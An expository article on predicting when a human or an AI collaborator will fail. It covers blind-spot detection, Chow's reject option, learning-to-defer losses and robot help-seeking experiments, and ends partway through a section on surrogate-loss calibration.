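# Predicting where a human or an AI collaborator will fail

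## Blind spots, hand-offs and what a team can gain

When a person and an AI system can both do a task, each tends to get some cases wrong that the other would get right. Failure prediction is the attempt to identify those cases in advance, so that each case goes to whichever party is more likely to get it right. It relies on a failure predictor, a model that estimates how likely a given party is to get a given case wrong. The idea has roots in machine learning, where engineers in the 1950s were designing classifiers that could decline to answer, and in research on how people and computers make decisions together.

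*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) describes a driving agent that learns in a simulator containing cars and trucks but no ambulances. The agent learns to handle everything in the simulator better than a person would. Its sensors can distinguish an ambulance from other vehicles, but it has learned to ignore the distinguishing features because nothing in training depended on them. On a real road, it will always treat an ambulance like any other vehicle. A human driver recognizes the ambulance at once and knows that it calls for different behavior, but is uneasy on a highway among large trucks and mostly avoids roads that have them.

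Each party here has a blind spot, a kind of situation in which it errs systematically. Ramakrishnan and colleagues make this exact with a quantity from reinforcement learning, Q(s, a): the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on. A situation lies in a party's blind spot if

Q(s, best action) − Q(s, the party's action) > ε,

where ε is a threshold for how costly a mistake has to be before it counts. A slightly early lane change falls below it. Failing to respond to an ambulance does not.

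A random error is one that no feature of the situation explains. Some drivers, for example, pick a poor action one time in five, whatever the road or traffic. A failure predictor can learn the pattern behind a blind spot, such as that a driver is likely to fail when trucks are nearby. From random errors it can learn only how often they happen, which is enough to choose the more reliable party when neither has a blind spot, but not to predict when the next error will occur.

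With estimates for both parties, a system can arrange a hand-off, the transfer of a case or of control from one party to the other. The agent drives among the trucks, and the person takes over near the ambulance. An ambulance surrounded by trucks could well be a joint blind spot, a situation in which both parties err and handing over does not help. Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave joint blind spots out of their method. That is a reasonable simplification for a first attempt, but a large one, because joint blind spots limit what any hand-off can achieve.

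### A thousand cases

Suppose an AI system and a person each answer the same 1,000 questions, and someone with the answer key sorts the results.

| | Cases | Right if the AI answers | Right if the person answers | Right under a perfect hand-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 690 | 690 | 690 | 690 |
| Only the AI right | 160 | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| Only the person right | 110 | 0 | 110 | 110 |
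| Neither right | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 800 (80%) | 960 (96%) |

A team can succeed here in two ways, which people often confuse. Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone. Complementarity means that it does better than both the person alone and the AI system alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone drew this distinction in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and called complementarity "human-AI synergy". A team that scores 83% on these questions shows augmentation, because the person alone scores 80%, but not complementarity, because the AI system alone scores higher than 83%.

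No hand-off rule can get the 40 cases in the "neither" row right, because it chooses between two answers and both are wrong. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves more generally that, for any task and any measure of error, a rule that only selects among the available answers cannot beat choosing the best one in each case. The rule's output in each case is one of those answers, so its error is at least as large as the smallest error among them, and averaging over cases preserves the inequality.

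To get past the ceiling, a team needs an answer that neither party gave. Averaging can produce one for numerical estimates. If the truth is 100 and the two parties guess 90 and 120, their average is closer than either guess. But averaging doesn't help with yes-or-no questions, because any average of two probabilities lies between them. If one party gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the other gives it 40%, the average can't exceed 40%. Discussion might still lead them to the right answer. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that when a question has several possible answers, a person and an AI system that exchange information may settle on one that neither first proposed.

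For high-stakes work, Ferrario favors a stricter standard of complementarity, which requires a team to do better than it would by taking the better party's answer in each case. He argues that when errors vary in size, a team can have a better average than either party and still do worse in every case than the better of the two available answers. Even the perfect hand-off rule gains nothing by this standard. The usual standard compares the team's overall score with the better party's overall score, and by that measure the same rule gains 11 points. The usual standard is more useful for deciding whether to set up a hand-off at all, since the realistic alternative is to let one party answer everything.

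The best accuracy a team can reach depends on how many errors the two parties share, as well as on their individual accuracies. If an AI system scores 85% and a person scores 80%, a perfect rule for choosing between them reaches 100% when they share none of the AI's 150 errors, but only 85% when they share all of them, in which case the person adds nothing. In general, the perfect rule's gain over the better party equals the smaller of the two "only one right" shares, which here is the 110 cases that only the person got right.

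In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's Sonnet model with committees of three online raters, taking each committee's majority or most common answer. They used 3,957 items from eight datasets on tasks that matter for overseeing AI, such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan. The model scored 65.3% and the human committees 62.5%. Only the humans were right on 12.7% of items and only the model on 15.5%, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would score 78.0%. Both were wrong on the remaining 22%. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that were hard for the models they screened, so the possible gain is probably larger than on an ordinary task.

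A team may not be able to achieve that potential gain, because the perfect rule requires knowing the correct answers, which nobody does when a case arrives. As Ferrario and colleagues stress, complementarity can be measured only afterwards. The team must instead rely on a failure predictor, and a poor one can lower its accuracy. A hand-off changes the score only on the 270 cases where exactly one party is right. If all 270 go to the person, the team gains 110 correct answers, loses 160, and ends at 80% accuracy.

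### The reject option

The oldest kind of failure predictor predicts only the machine's failures. In 1957 C. K. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. Worn printing made some characters ambiguous, so Chow's design let the machine reject a character rather than guess. In 1970 Chow worked out the tradeoff between errors and rejections. Ashok Agrawala's anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both the 1957 and 1970 papers.

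Suppose a correct answer carries no penalty, a wrong answer a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of c. If the most likely answer in a given case has probability m, giving that answer carries an average penalty of 1 − m, so the machine should answer only when m is greater than 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection penalty of 0.2, with which the machine answers when the probability is above 0.8 and otherwise abstains. Lowering c makes the machine abstain more often and reduces its coverage, the share of cases that it answers itself.

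Chow proved that no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rate of rejection. He also notes in the 1970 paper that the machine would have read some of the rejected characters correctly, and that each error removed takes more rejections as the error rate falls, so removing the last few takes a great many. All of this assumes that the machine's probabilities are right. In practice, they must at least be calibrated, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right.

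Chow proposed that rejected characters go to "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection", so his model includes the person, but only as the constant penalty c. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) identifies this constant penalty as the assumption behind the whole approach. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) defines the error of the whole system as the machine's error on the cases it keeps plus the person's error on the cases it passes on. Replacing the person's error with a fixed penalty per case gives the reject option. The two are equivalent if the person does equally well on every case, for example if a driver is as comfortable among trucks as on an empty road.

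Madras and colleagues illustrate this problem with the example of a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognizing the unpigmented kind. The reject option sends those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse than the model at recognizing this kind, the hand-off makes the diagnosis less reliable, and the model should have answered despite its low confidence. Conversely, if the doctor knows an illness well, the model should hand over even cases about which it is fairly confident.

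Suppose the AI system has low confidence on 300 of the thousand cases and passes them all to the person. It would have got 180 of these right and 120 wrong, so its confidence is a decent guide to its own errors. The person corrects 90 of the 120, and the team's result then depends on how the person does on the other 180. If the person gets 60 of them wrong, the team gains 30 answers overall and scores 88%. If the person gets 120 of them wrong, the team loses 30 and scores 82%, which is worse than the AI alone. Both outcomes fit the table. The AI system, its confidence and both parties' overall accuracy are the same in each, so a rule based only on the AI's confidence can't distinguish between them.

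Part of the fault lies with the AI's imperfect confidence. If the system could identify exactly the 150 cases it would get wrong, handing over only those would reach the full 96%, and the person would waste time only on the 40 they would also get wrong. No real system comes close to that. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test in which a rule of this kind routed 122 low-confidence items to people. The AI had been wrong on 76 of them, so low confidence did help find its weak cases. But it had been right on the other 46, more than a third of the items, and there the person could at best match its answer.

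The reject option is still used, now under the name selective prediction. It makes sense when the fallback is equally reliable on every case, or when there is no particular person to model. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces selective prediction to Chow and treats deferring to human experts as a separate line of research. When a particular person receives the cases, a good hand-off requires estimates of both that person's chance of error and the machine's.

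### Who should hold the model of failure

Researchers disagree about who or what should make such estimates. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use a separate model, outside both parties, because they hold that neither the agent nor the human understands the other's blind spots. Learning to defer takes broadly the same approach, using cases with known answers and recorded human answers to train a rule that decides who responds. A second option is for the AI system to estimate the person's errors along with its own. A third is for the person to learn the AI system's error boundary (the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong) and use it to decide when to accept or override the system's answers. Mozannar and Sontag describe this arrangement as the reverse of theirs. A fourth is to use no such model and give the whole task to the party with the better record. In the thousand cases,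 this guarantees 85% accuracy, which is 11 points below the best possible result but above the 82% that a badly aimed hand-off rule would achieve. On average, experiments so far support this fourth option. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled results from 420 papers on generative AI and found that human-AI teams beat people working alone by about half a standard deviation. In the much smaller set of comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the teams fell about a third of a standard deviation short of the better party, though results varied widely between experiments.

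## Separate error models for the person and the agent, learned from simulation and demonstrations

Ramakrishnan and colleagues want a third model because neither the driving agent nor the person can warn that the agent will fail near the ambulance. The agent's estimate of its own uncertainty would come from the same incomplete training that caused the failure, so it drives past with full confidence. A person who doesn't know what the simulator left out has no reason to expect trouble near an ambulance. The third model learns both parties' blind spots from the places where their behavior differs.

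### Modeling the agent alone

The group began with an easier problem, in which only one party needs a model. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, paired a flawed agent with a reliable helper and used the helper's feedback to learn where the agent goes wrong. The agent lacks a feature that would distinguish an ambulance from a large white car, so it responds to both in the same way. The researchers count a situation the agent perceives as a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in even one of the real situations that look that way to it.

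Retraining can't fix such an agent, because it would learn to pull over either for every large white vehicle or for none. But if ambulances tend to be large, a predictor can learn that large vehicles are risky and have the agent ask for help near them. Other work uses human feedback to repair the agent itself. *TRANSIC* (2024), for instance, uses people's corrections to transfer robot manipulation skills from a simulator to real hardware. That kind of repair works only if the robot can perceive the difference it should respond to.

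The helper can give feedback by watching the agent and stopping it before an unacceptable action (a correction), or by doing the task while the agent notes where it would have acted differently (a demonstration). Demonstrations take less effort from the helper, but a difference in action is only weak evidence that the agent is wrong, since both actions may be acceptable. To correct errors in the resulting labels, the group used the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which estimates the true label of each situation, uses those labels to estimate how often the feedback is wrong, and repeats until both estimates stop changing.

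One test used a version of the game Flappy Bird in which the bird must fly low near copper pipes and the agent can't tell copper from steel. With a lenient helper, who objects only to serious mistakes, an agent that never asked for help scored −316 on average and one that always asked scored 13. A predictor trained on corrections raised the score to −125 while asking 14% of the time. When the predictor was trained instead on demonstrations in which the helper had reviewed every disagreement and cleared the harmless ones, the agent scored −373, worse than if it had never asked, even though the review should have produced better labels. The helper had flown low from the start, so the predictor learned that the opening positions were safe, and the agent then flew high from those positions without asking.

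Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, also found that better prediction did not guarantee better results. In a game about catching good fruit and avoiding bad, they replaced the optimal helper with one that picked at random among acceptable actions. The more varied data made blind spots easier to recognize. The predictor's F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of blind spots it catches, rose from 0.13 to 0.63 on situations it had seen. But the agent's reward fell from 45 to −10, because the predictor underestimated how common blind spots are and the agent asked for help in 15% of steps instead of 29%. The less accurate predictor had led to higher reward because it was too cautious. A good hand-off therefore depends on estimating how often each party fails, as well as recognizing where.

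### Three worlds

The 2019 method no longer assumes that the human helper is reliable. Like the agent, the person has blind spots, and the person also makes random errors. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe three worlds. The agent trains in the simulator, and the person drives in a "demonstration world", which has ambulances but few large vehicles. The real world contains everything in both, and neither the agent nor the person has experienced all of it.

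*Error discovery through human-AI collaboration*, Ramakrishnan's 2019 doctoral thesis, joins these lines of work. The agent's limitation in the thesis also differs from the one in the 2018 paper. It comes from selective attention, meaning that the person and the agent both perceive plenty, but each attends to only some of it.

The method starts with the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), the records of its simulator training, the full list of features its sensors provide, and a limited set of human demonstrations. It has no real-world rewards and no set of correct answers. It therefore can't apply the definition of a blind spot directly, because that definition compares real-world Q-values (the total reward to expect from each action), which are unknown. The rest of the method approximates this comparison.

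The agent can sense ambulances, so it could learn to drive near them. But Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that learning the right behavior can take far more data than learning where the current behavior is wrong. This is plausible for driving, where a few examples are enough to learn that ambulances matter but not how to respond in every lane and at every distance.

### Finding the ignored features

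The first step is behavior cloning, which means fitting a model to predict the person's action from the features of the situation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use logistic regression, a simple model that gives each feature a weight, and treat the features with nonzero weights as the ones the person uses. The clone then stands in for the person's policy. Features that don't affect the person's driving should get no weight, such as the color of trees that are green in the simulator and red on the road.

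Some features on the list will duplicate information the agent already has. Suppose the agent judges the distance to the car ahead with a proximity sensor, while the clone relies on a camera feature that detects cars. The agent ignores the camera feature, but its proximity sensor already gives it the information it needs. If the method treated that feature as a sign of an agent blind spot, it would raise an alarm at every car.

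A greedy elimination step removes such duplicates:

1. Combine the agent's features with the clone's, and measure how accurately a model using all of them predicts the demonstrations.
2. Remove each of the clone's additional features in turn, retraining the model each time.
3. If the best of these reduced models is no less accurate than the original, drop the feature it did without.
4. Repeat until every further removal lowers accuracy.

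The features that remain form the set of missing features, which in the driving example should be the ones that detect ambulances. The procedure can go wrong when features matter only in combination, because it tests them one at a time. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but report that the procedure kept enough features to perform well in their experiments.

Feedback that looks inconsistent can also reveal a missing feature. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) studied a simulated delivery robot that adjusts its independence according to human approvals and overrides, an approach introduced in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020). In one example, a person approves half of the robot's requests to open a closed door and refuses the other half. The answers look random until the robot adds the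 size of the door to its model and finds that the person approves every light door and refuses every heavy one. This works only if the person answers consistently. The robot also treats the answers as authoritative, whereas the method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues has to allow for the person being wrong.

### Turning disagreements into labels

The second step labels each recorded state as safe or as a blind spot, separately for the person and the agent. The labeling rules depend on where the state came from.

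| Source of the state | What the method finds | Agent's label | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The clone's action is much worse than the agent's | Safe | Blind spot |
| Simulator | The clone's action is about as good | Safe | Safe |
| Demonstrations | Both would take the same action | Safe | Safe |
| Demonstrations | The actions differ and a missing feature is present | Blind spot | Safe |
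| Demonstrations | The actions differ and no missing feature is present | Safe | Blind spot |

The method assumes that the agent acts optimally in the simulator, so it can use the Q-values the agent estimated during training to measure how bad a disagreement is there. For example, if the agent would slow down behind a truck and the clone predicts that the person would not, the method subtracts the Q-value of the clone's action from that of the agent's. If the difference is above the threshold ε, the method labels the situation a human blind spot.

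The demonstrations don't include Q-values, so the method uses the missing features to decide who is at fault. If the person and the agent would act differently when an ambulance is nearby, the person is probably responding to something the agent ignores, so the method labels the case as a blind spot of the agent. If they differ on an ordinary stretch of road, the method attributes the difference to a random human error.

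Labeling the person's random errors as blind spots lets the predictor learn the person's general level of risk and favor the agent on ordinary roads. Without these labels, it would rate both parties as equally safe there and might give control to either.

### From labels to a hand-off

Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimate how common each kind of blind spot is in the real world and resample the training data to match. Simulated data is easy to generate but demonstrations are scarce, so without resampling, human blind spots would dominate the training data only because the simulator had produced more data.

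Let h be the share of real-world states that are human blind spots, a the share that are agent blind spots, and n the share where both parties can act safely. The simulator contains human blind spots and safe states but no agent blind spots, so the proportion of human blind spots in it should be h/(h + n). By the same reasoning, the proportion of agent blind spots in the demonstrations should be a/(a + n). If the labels mark 30% of simulator states as human blind spots and 20% of demonstration states as agent blind spots, then

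h/(h + n) = 0.30

a/(a + n) = 0.20

a + h + n = 1

The simulator's proportion gives h ≈ 0.43n, and the demonstrations' proportion gives a = 0.25n. Substituting both into the last equation gives 1.68n = 1. So about 60% of the real world is safe for both, 26% is a human blind spot and 15% is an agent blind spot (the figures add to 101% because of rounding).

This calculation assumes that each world has a realistic mixture of safe states and blind spots. Simulator designers often have good reason to break that assumption, for example by adding trucks to give the agent more practice with them. If the added trucks raised the simulator's proportion of human blind spots from 30% to 60%, the same equations would put human blind spots at 55% of the real world and agent blind spots at 9%. The predictor would then predict fewer agent failures near ambulances, although nothing about ambulances had changed.

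The method trains two random forests on the resampled data. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the data. The trees' combined votes give a probability. One forest estimates the probability that a state is an agent blind spot, and the other estimates the probability that it is a human blind spot. The agent acts if its estimated risk is no higher than the person's, and otherwise the person takes over.

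The rule gives control to whichever of the two has the lower estimated risk of failing. For example, the person drives if an ambulance puts the agent's risk at 80% and the person's at 10%, and the agent drives if a truck puts the agent's risk at 5% and the person's at 70%. If an ambulance among trucks put the agent's risk at 80% and the person's at 70%, the person would drive despite probably failing. A system could use the two estimates to recognize such a case and slow down or stop, but this rule doesn't. It also ignores the drawbacks of switching. Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose it as a simple way to test the predictors and mention that a system could instead try to keep the number of hand-offs low.

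### Experiments in two games

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in Catcher, a fruit-catching game, and in a driving game. Catcher's simulator has red and blue fruits of a single size, so the agent learns to ignore size. The demonstration world has only blue fruits, some large and some small. The agent's blind spot is large blue fruit, and the person's is small red fruit. Twenty texture features differ between the simulator and the real world but don't affect the right move. The driving game has a three-lane highway with cars, trucks and ambulances, and 20 irrelevant features that describe trees.

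They compared the learned hand-off with the agent acting alone, the person acting alone, and an "optimal" hand-off. They trained the optimal one directly in the real world, with access to its rewards, to choose who should act in each state. The learned hand-off never received a real-world reward, but in both games it came close to the optimal one and earned much more than either party alone, so the simulated teams achieved complementarity in the sense of section 1. These results held as they varied how much of the world was an agent blind spot.

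In the driving game, however, even the optimal hand-off earned less as agent blind spots became more common, because the states became harder. With several ambulances around, neither policy might have a safe action, so correctly predicting who will fail may not prevent the failure.

The hand-off worked poorly without feature selection. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested a version that used every feature, with trees that were green in the simulator and red in the real world. The predictor associated red trees with agent blind spots, so it always gave the person control, and the team did only as well as the person alone. A system that hands over control whenever a situation looks unfamiliar would have the same problem, because the road would always look unfamiliar. The full method learned to ignore the trees, and with enough demonstrations it matched the optimal hand-off.

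They then added random errors to the person's driving. Every team did worse as the errors increased, but the learned hand-off held up best because it gave more of the driving to the agent. It even beat the "optimal" hand-off, which was no longer optimal because they had trained it with a person who made no random errors. The result supports labeling random errors, but it doesn't mean that the method can beat the best possible hand-off.

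### What the simulated person hides

The "human" in both games was a trained policy, and no person took part. This matters more here than in most early tests because the method finds human blind spots by predicting what the clone would do near a truck, but the demonstrations come from roads with few trucks or none. A clone fitted to them is unlikely to give trucks any weight, so it predicts that the person will drive as if the trucks weren't there.

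That prediction is about right for the simulated person, whose policy also learned in a world without trucks. A real driver who avoids truck routes still sees trucks and probably leaves them extra room. The method could therefore label a nervous but capable driver as blind to trucks because the demonstrations never showed that driver near one. A few demonstrations among trucks would test this, but they would put the driver outside the conditions in which the method assumes they are comfortable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2020) list tests with real users as future work and expect smaller samples and delayed corrections to make the labels noisier.

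The assumption that the agent is optimal in the simulator also matters a lot, because the method attributes every serious disagreement there to an error by the person. If the agent had learned a bad habit around trucks, the labels would mark the person as at fault even when the person drove better, and the system would hand control to the worse driver. The 2020 paper did test an undertrained agent, but with the earlier method, in which a reliable helper answers every call. That agent was more cautious, asking for help in 51% of steps instead of 29%, and its reward rose from 45 to 54. The 2019 labeling rules would tend to make a weak agent defer to the person less, because they count unexplained disagreements as the person's errors.

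The method also needs features that help predict the blind spots, even if imperfectly. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a noisy detector that picks up 30% of ambulances, which would let the system hand over in those cases but miss the rest. Someone has to supply these features. Both games used a short, readable list of them, with entries such as whether there is a truck in the left lane at a given distance. An agent that learns directly from camera images has no such list, and the researchers suggest building one from the high-level features that deep networks detect.

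Finally, leaving out joint blind spots distorts the method's other estimates. The method never labels a recorded state as a blind spot for both parties, and the three shares in its prior calculation must add up to 100%. If 10% of the world were actually a joint blind spot, the true shares in the worked example would be about 54% safe for both, 23% human blind spots and 13% agent blind spots. The equations would still return 60%, 26% and 15%. The games partly avoid this problem through their definitions of blind spots. In Catcher, a large red fruit would combine the size the agent ignores with the color the person ignores, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues list only large blue and small red fruits as blind spots. These games can't measure how often real people and AI systems fail together.

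### Inferring what an actor cannot see

A disagreement shows that something went wrong, but not why. A cook who puts sugar in the soup may have mistaken it for salt, which a label on the jar would fix, or may have forgotten the recipe, which practice would fix. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Generative Error Model, a method for telling such causes apart in an "actor", which can be a person or a machine.

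The model describes how an error comes about. The world has a true state, made up of features. The actor has a blind-spot vector b, a list of zeros and ones in which a one means that the actor can't observe that feature. The actor fills the gap with an assumption, such as that every object is green, and then takes the best action for the world as it imagines it. It also deviates from that action at some rate η, which stands for carelessness, poor memory and everything else. Given recorded behavior D, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each combination of blind spots and noise:

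P(b, η | D) ∝ P(D | b, η) P(b) P(η)

Suppose an actor should approach green objects and avoid red ones, but it walks up to ten red objects in a row. If it can't see color, takes every object for green and deviates from its intended action 10% of the time, the probability of this behavior is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If it sees color perfectly but deviates 40% of the time, the probability is 0.4^10, or about 0.01%, so the ten mistakes are much better evidence that the actor can't see color than that it is careless.

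Ramakrishnan and colleagues first tried this on a simulated color-blind agent, which had to collect green objects on a grid and avoid red ones. After 100 observations, the model gave 70% probability to the correct answer, that the agent saw the object's position but not its color. It was much worse at estimating noise, putting the rate at 40% when it was actually 10%. Including noise still helped, because a version that assumed almost no noise attributed every careless action to another blind spot.

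In the other experiment, real people studied a menu of three dishes for two minutes and then prepared 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen. The researchers had made the salt and sugar indistinguishable. About 24% of the recorded actions were errors, with 7 percentage points from the salt and sugar and 17 from other mistakes. The model had to infer which ingredient locations, up to three out of 14, a participant couldn't identify. There are 470 possible answers, so a random guess would be right about 0.2% of the time. The model was exactly right about 30% of the time. It also inferred that participants most likely mistook the salt for sugar.

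That is a good result given that most of the errors were unrelated to the blind spot, but the model still identified the wrong set of locations for most participants. It also had much more information than the 2019 method. The observer knows every relevant feature of the world, the best action in each state, and which of the actor's actions were errors. A flight instructor watching a trainee in a simulator has that knowledge, but a system sharing the controls on an unfamiliar road does not, so the model is better suited to diagnosing a person's errors during training than to deciding on hand-offs as they arise.

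### Managers, deep agents and a real robot

A system that can learn from the consequences of its hand-offs doesn't need labels inferred from disagreements. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023), in *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems*, trained a "manager" to assign a simulated car to a human or an autonomous driver, penalizing it for collisions and for switching too often. They impaired the drivers' sensing with conditions such as fog and darkness, sometimes for both drivers at once. Delegation can't prevent a collision that neither driver can avoid, but the trained manager avoided collisions whenever either driver could. It prevented up to 26 avoidable collisions that occurred under a manager choosing at random.

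The human driver in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024) was again simulated. When distracted, this driver detects no other vehicles, and the manager learned to match the result of the autonomous driver alone, which was correct but easy in this case. The larger drawback of learning from reward is that the manager must experience the collisions it is supposed to prevent, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Ramakrishnan and colleagues wanted to learn the blind spots before anyone drove on a real road.

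Deep networks bring back the problem of missing feature lists. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 ways for an agent to decide when to give control to an expert, across 19 environments including mazes, video games and robot manipulation. Many of these methods relied on the agent's confidence or on how unfamiliar the situation looked. The agent trains without the expert, and the test environments differ from the training ones. No method came first in more than three environments, and calling the expert at random, at a well-chosen rate, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

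One finding from Danesh and colleagues supports a premise of the separate-model position. They used access to the expert and the test environments to train near-optimal decision rules. In 15 of the 19 environments, rules given the raw situation did better than rules given only the agent's internal representations or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues suggest that an agent trained only to do a task alone doesn't develop easily extractable information about its own uncertainty. But their experts were simulated and competent, so the experiments provide little evidence about how to model a fallible person.

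The closest test on a real robot is more encouraging. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 134 simulated episodes of a robot exploring tunnel-like spaces. The network predicts how much progress the robot will make on its own and how much it will make if a person steps in. These predictions correspond roughly to those of the two random forests, but they estimate progress instead of the risk of a bad action. A third part of the network learns from reward when to ask for help.

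In simulation, they compared the full system with a rule that used only the two predictions. The rule asked for help when the robot's expected progress was low and the expected progress after help was high enough. With simulated novices, the explored area was 190 square meters with a conventional alarm that went off when the robot stalled, 205 with the two-prediction rule and 217 with the full system. With simulated experts, the figures were 199, 219 and 232. The two predictions alone therefore accounted for a little over half of the improvement over the alarm, and learning from the longer-term consequences of asking accounted for the rest.

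Jiang and colleagues then had 20 people supervise a four-legged Spot robot outdoors while also checking images of objects it had detected. The robot explored 678 square meters per session with the learned alerts, 596 with the conventional alarm and 569 with no alerts. The learned system gave 10.7 alerts per session, compared with 17 from the conventional alarm, and 63% of its alerts led to an intervention followed by progress, compared with 47% for the conventional alarm. Participants reported the lowest workload with the learned system, although they didn't trust the robot more.

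A robot that makes progress after an intervention might have freed itself without help. To check, the researchers replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help, and found that help added 7.7 square meters on average. The outdoor sessions had no such comparison, because a person supervised the robot in all of them. They show that better-timed requests improve the team's work, but not whether the team did better than the robot would have alone.

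## Learning to defer: a trained rule that decides who answers

Ramakrishnan and colleagues had to infer from disagreements whether the person or the agent was at fault. Learning to defer avoids that problem because it requires past cases that include both the correct answer and the answer a person gave. A chest X-ray case might include the image, one radiologist's reading, and the consensus of three other radiologists as the correct answer. A system can then learn directly where the person errs and where the machine does.

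Madras and colleagues introduced the method. They treat the person as a black box that training can't change and that may have information the machine lacks. In one test, the task was to predict from criminal defendants' records who would reoffend. A second neural network stood in for the person. It also knew whether the defendant had committed a violent offense on release, so for violent reoffenders it effectively had the answer. To make it inconsistent, the researchers flipped its predictions 30% of the time for defendants below the average age, which left it less accurate overall than the machine. The best deferring systems still did better than either party alone. Compared with systems that used the reject option, they deferred to the simulated person on more of the older defendants, for whom it was reliable, and fewer of the younger ones.

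### The loss and the optimal rule

Let x be what the machine sees of a case, y the correct answer, h(x) the machine's answer and m the person's answer. The rejector r(x) equals 1 if the system defers and 0 if the machine answers. The team's error rate, called the deferral loss, is

L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y} ]

where E is the average over cases, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

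In each case there are only two options, so the best rule picks the one with the lower chance of error. The machine should give its most probable answer, and the rejector should defer when

P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x)

The system defers when the person is at least as likely to be right on this case as the machine's best answer. If the machine has a 70% chance of being right and the person an 80% chance, deferring cuts the risk of error from 30% to 20%. If consulting the person adds a fixed penalty c, on the same scale as errors, the system defers only when the person's advantage is larger than c.

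Suppose the machine has a 35% chance of being right and the person has a 40% chance. The rule still defers to the person, and the team gets 60% of such cases wrong. Like the hand-off rule in section 2, this rule picks whoever is more likely to be right, even in a joint blind spot, where both will probably be wrong.

The person's 80% in the first example is an average over all the cases the machine can't distinguish. A doctor who has examined the patients may be nearly certain about some of these cases and guessing about others, but the rejector can't separate the two.

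### A surrogate loss with a "defer" class

No standard training method can minimize the deferral loss directly. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. But the deferral loss counts errors, and a small step usually changes no answers. The loss stays constant until an answer changes, then jumps, so gradient descent usually has no direction to follow.

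The problem is hard even for very simple models. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied yes-or-no questions in which the classifier and the rejector each divide the cases with a single straight boundary. They proved that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding a pair of boundaries that does noticeably better than guessing, even when some pair makes no errors. The equivalent problem for a classifier on its own is easy. The difficulty comes from choosing both boundaries at once, because the classifier should be fitted to the cases it keeps, but which cases it should keep depends on how well it handles them. The group also gave an exact integer-programming method that works for datasets of moderate size.

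The usual way out is a surrogate loss, a smoother function whose minimum leads to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, built one by treating deferral as an extra class. For a task with K possible answers, the network produces K + 1 scores, one for each answer and one for "defer". The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the system takes the option with the largest share. The loss on one training case is

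−log p(y) − 1{m = y} · log p(defer)

where p(y) is the share of the correct answer. The first term is the ordinary loss for training a classifier, and it shrinks as the correct answer's share grows. The second term applies only when the person was right, and it shrinks as the share of "defer" grows.

To see why this leads to the right decisions, average the loss over all the cases that look like x. Let q be the person's chance of being right on them. The average is

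−Σ P(y | x) · log p(y) − q · log p(defer)

The weights in front of the logarithms add up to 1 + q, because the probabilities of the K answers add up to 1. A sum of this form is smallest when each share is proportional to its weight, so the best shares are

p(y) = P(y | x) / (1 + q)

p(defer) = q / (1 + q)

All the shares have the same denominator, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when q is larger than the probability of every answer, which is the optimal rule. Suppose the machine assigns a 70% probability to one answer to a yes-or-no question, and the person has an 80% chance of being right. The weights are then 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, the shares are 39%, 17% and 44%, and the system defers.

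A surrogate with this property is consistent, meaning that minimizing it over all possible functions, with unlimited data, gives the same decisions as minimizing the deferral loss itself. This guarantee doesn't cover real systems, which have limited data and limited models, or the probabilities, which people may want to use as well as the decisions. The surrogate's known defects all arise in these cases.

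### Inflated estimates of the person's accuracy

The formula for p(defer) can be turned around to recover the person's chance of being right:

q = p(defer) / (1 − p(defer))

With a share of 44%, the formula gives back the 80%. But nothing in training keeps the share below one half. If the network gives "defer" a share of 60%, the formula implies that the person is right 150% of the time.

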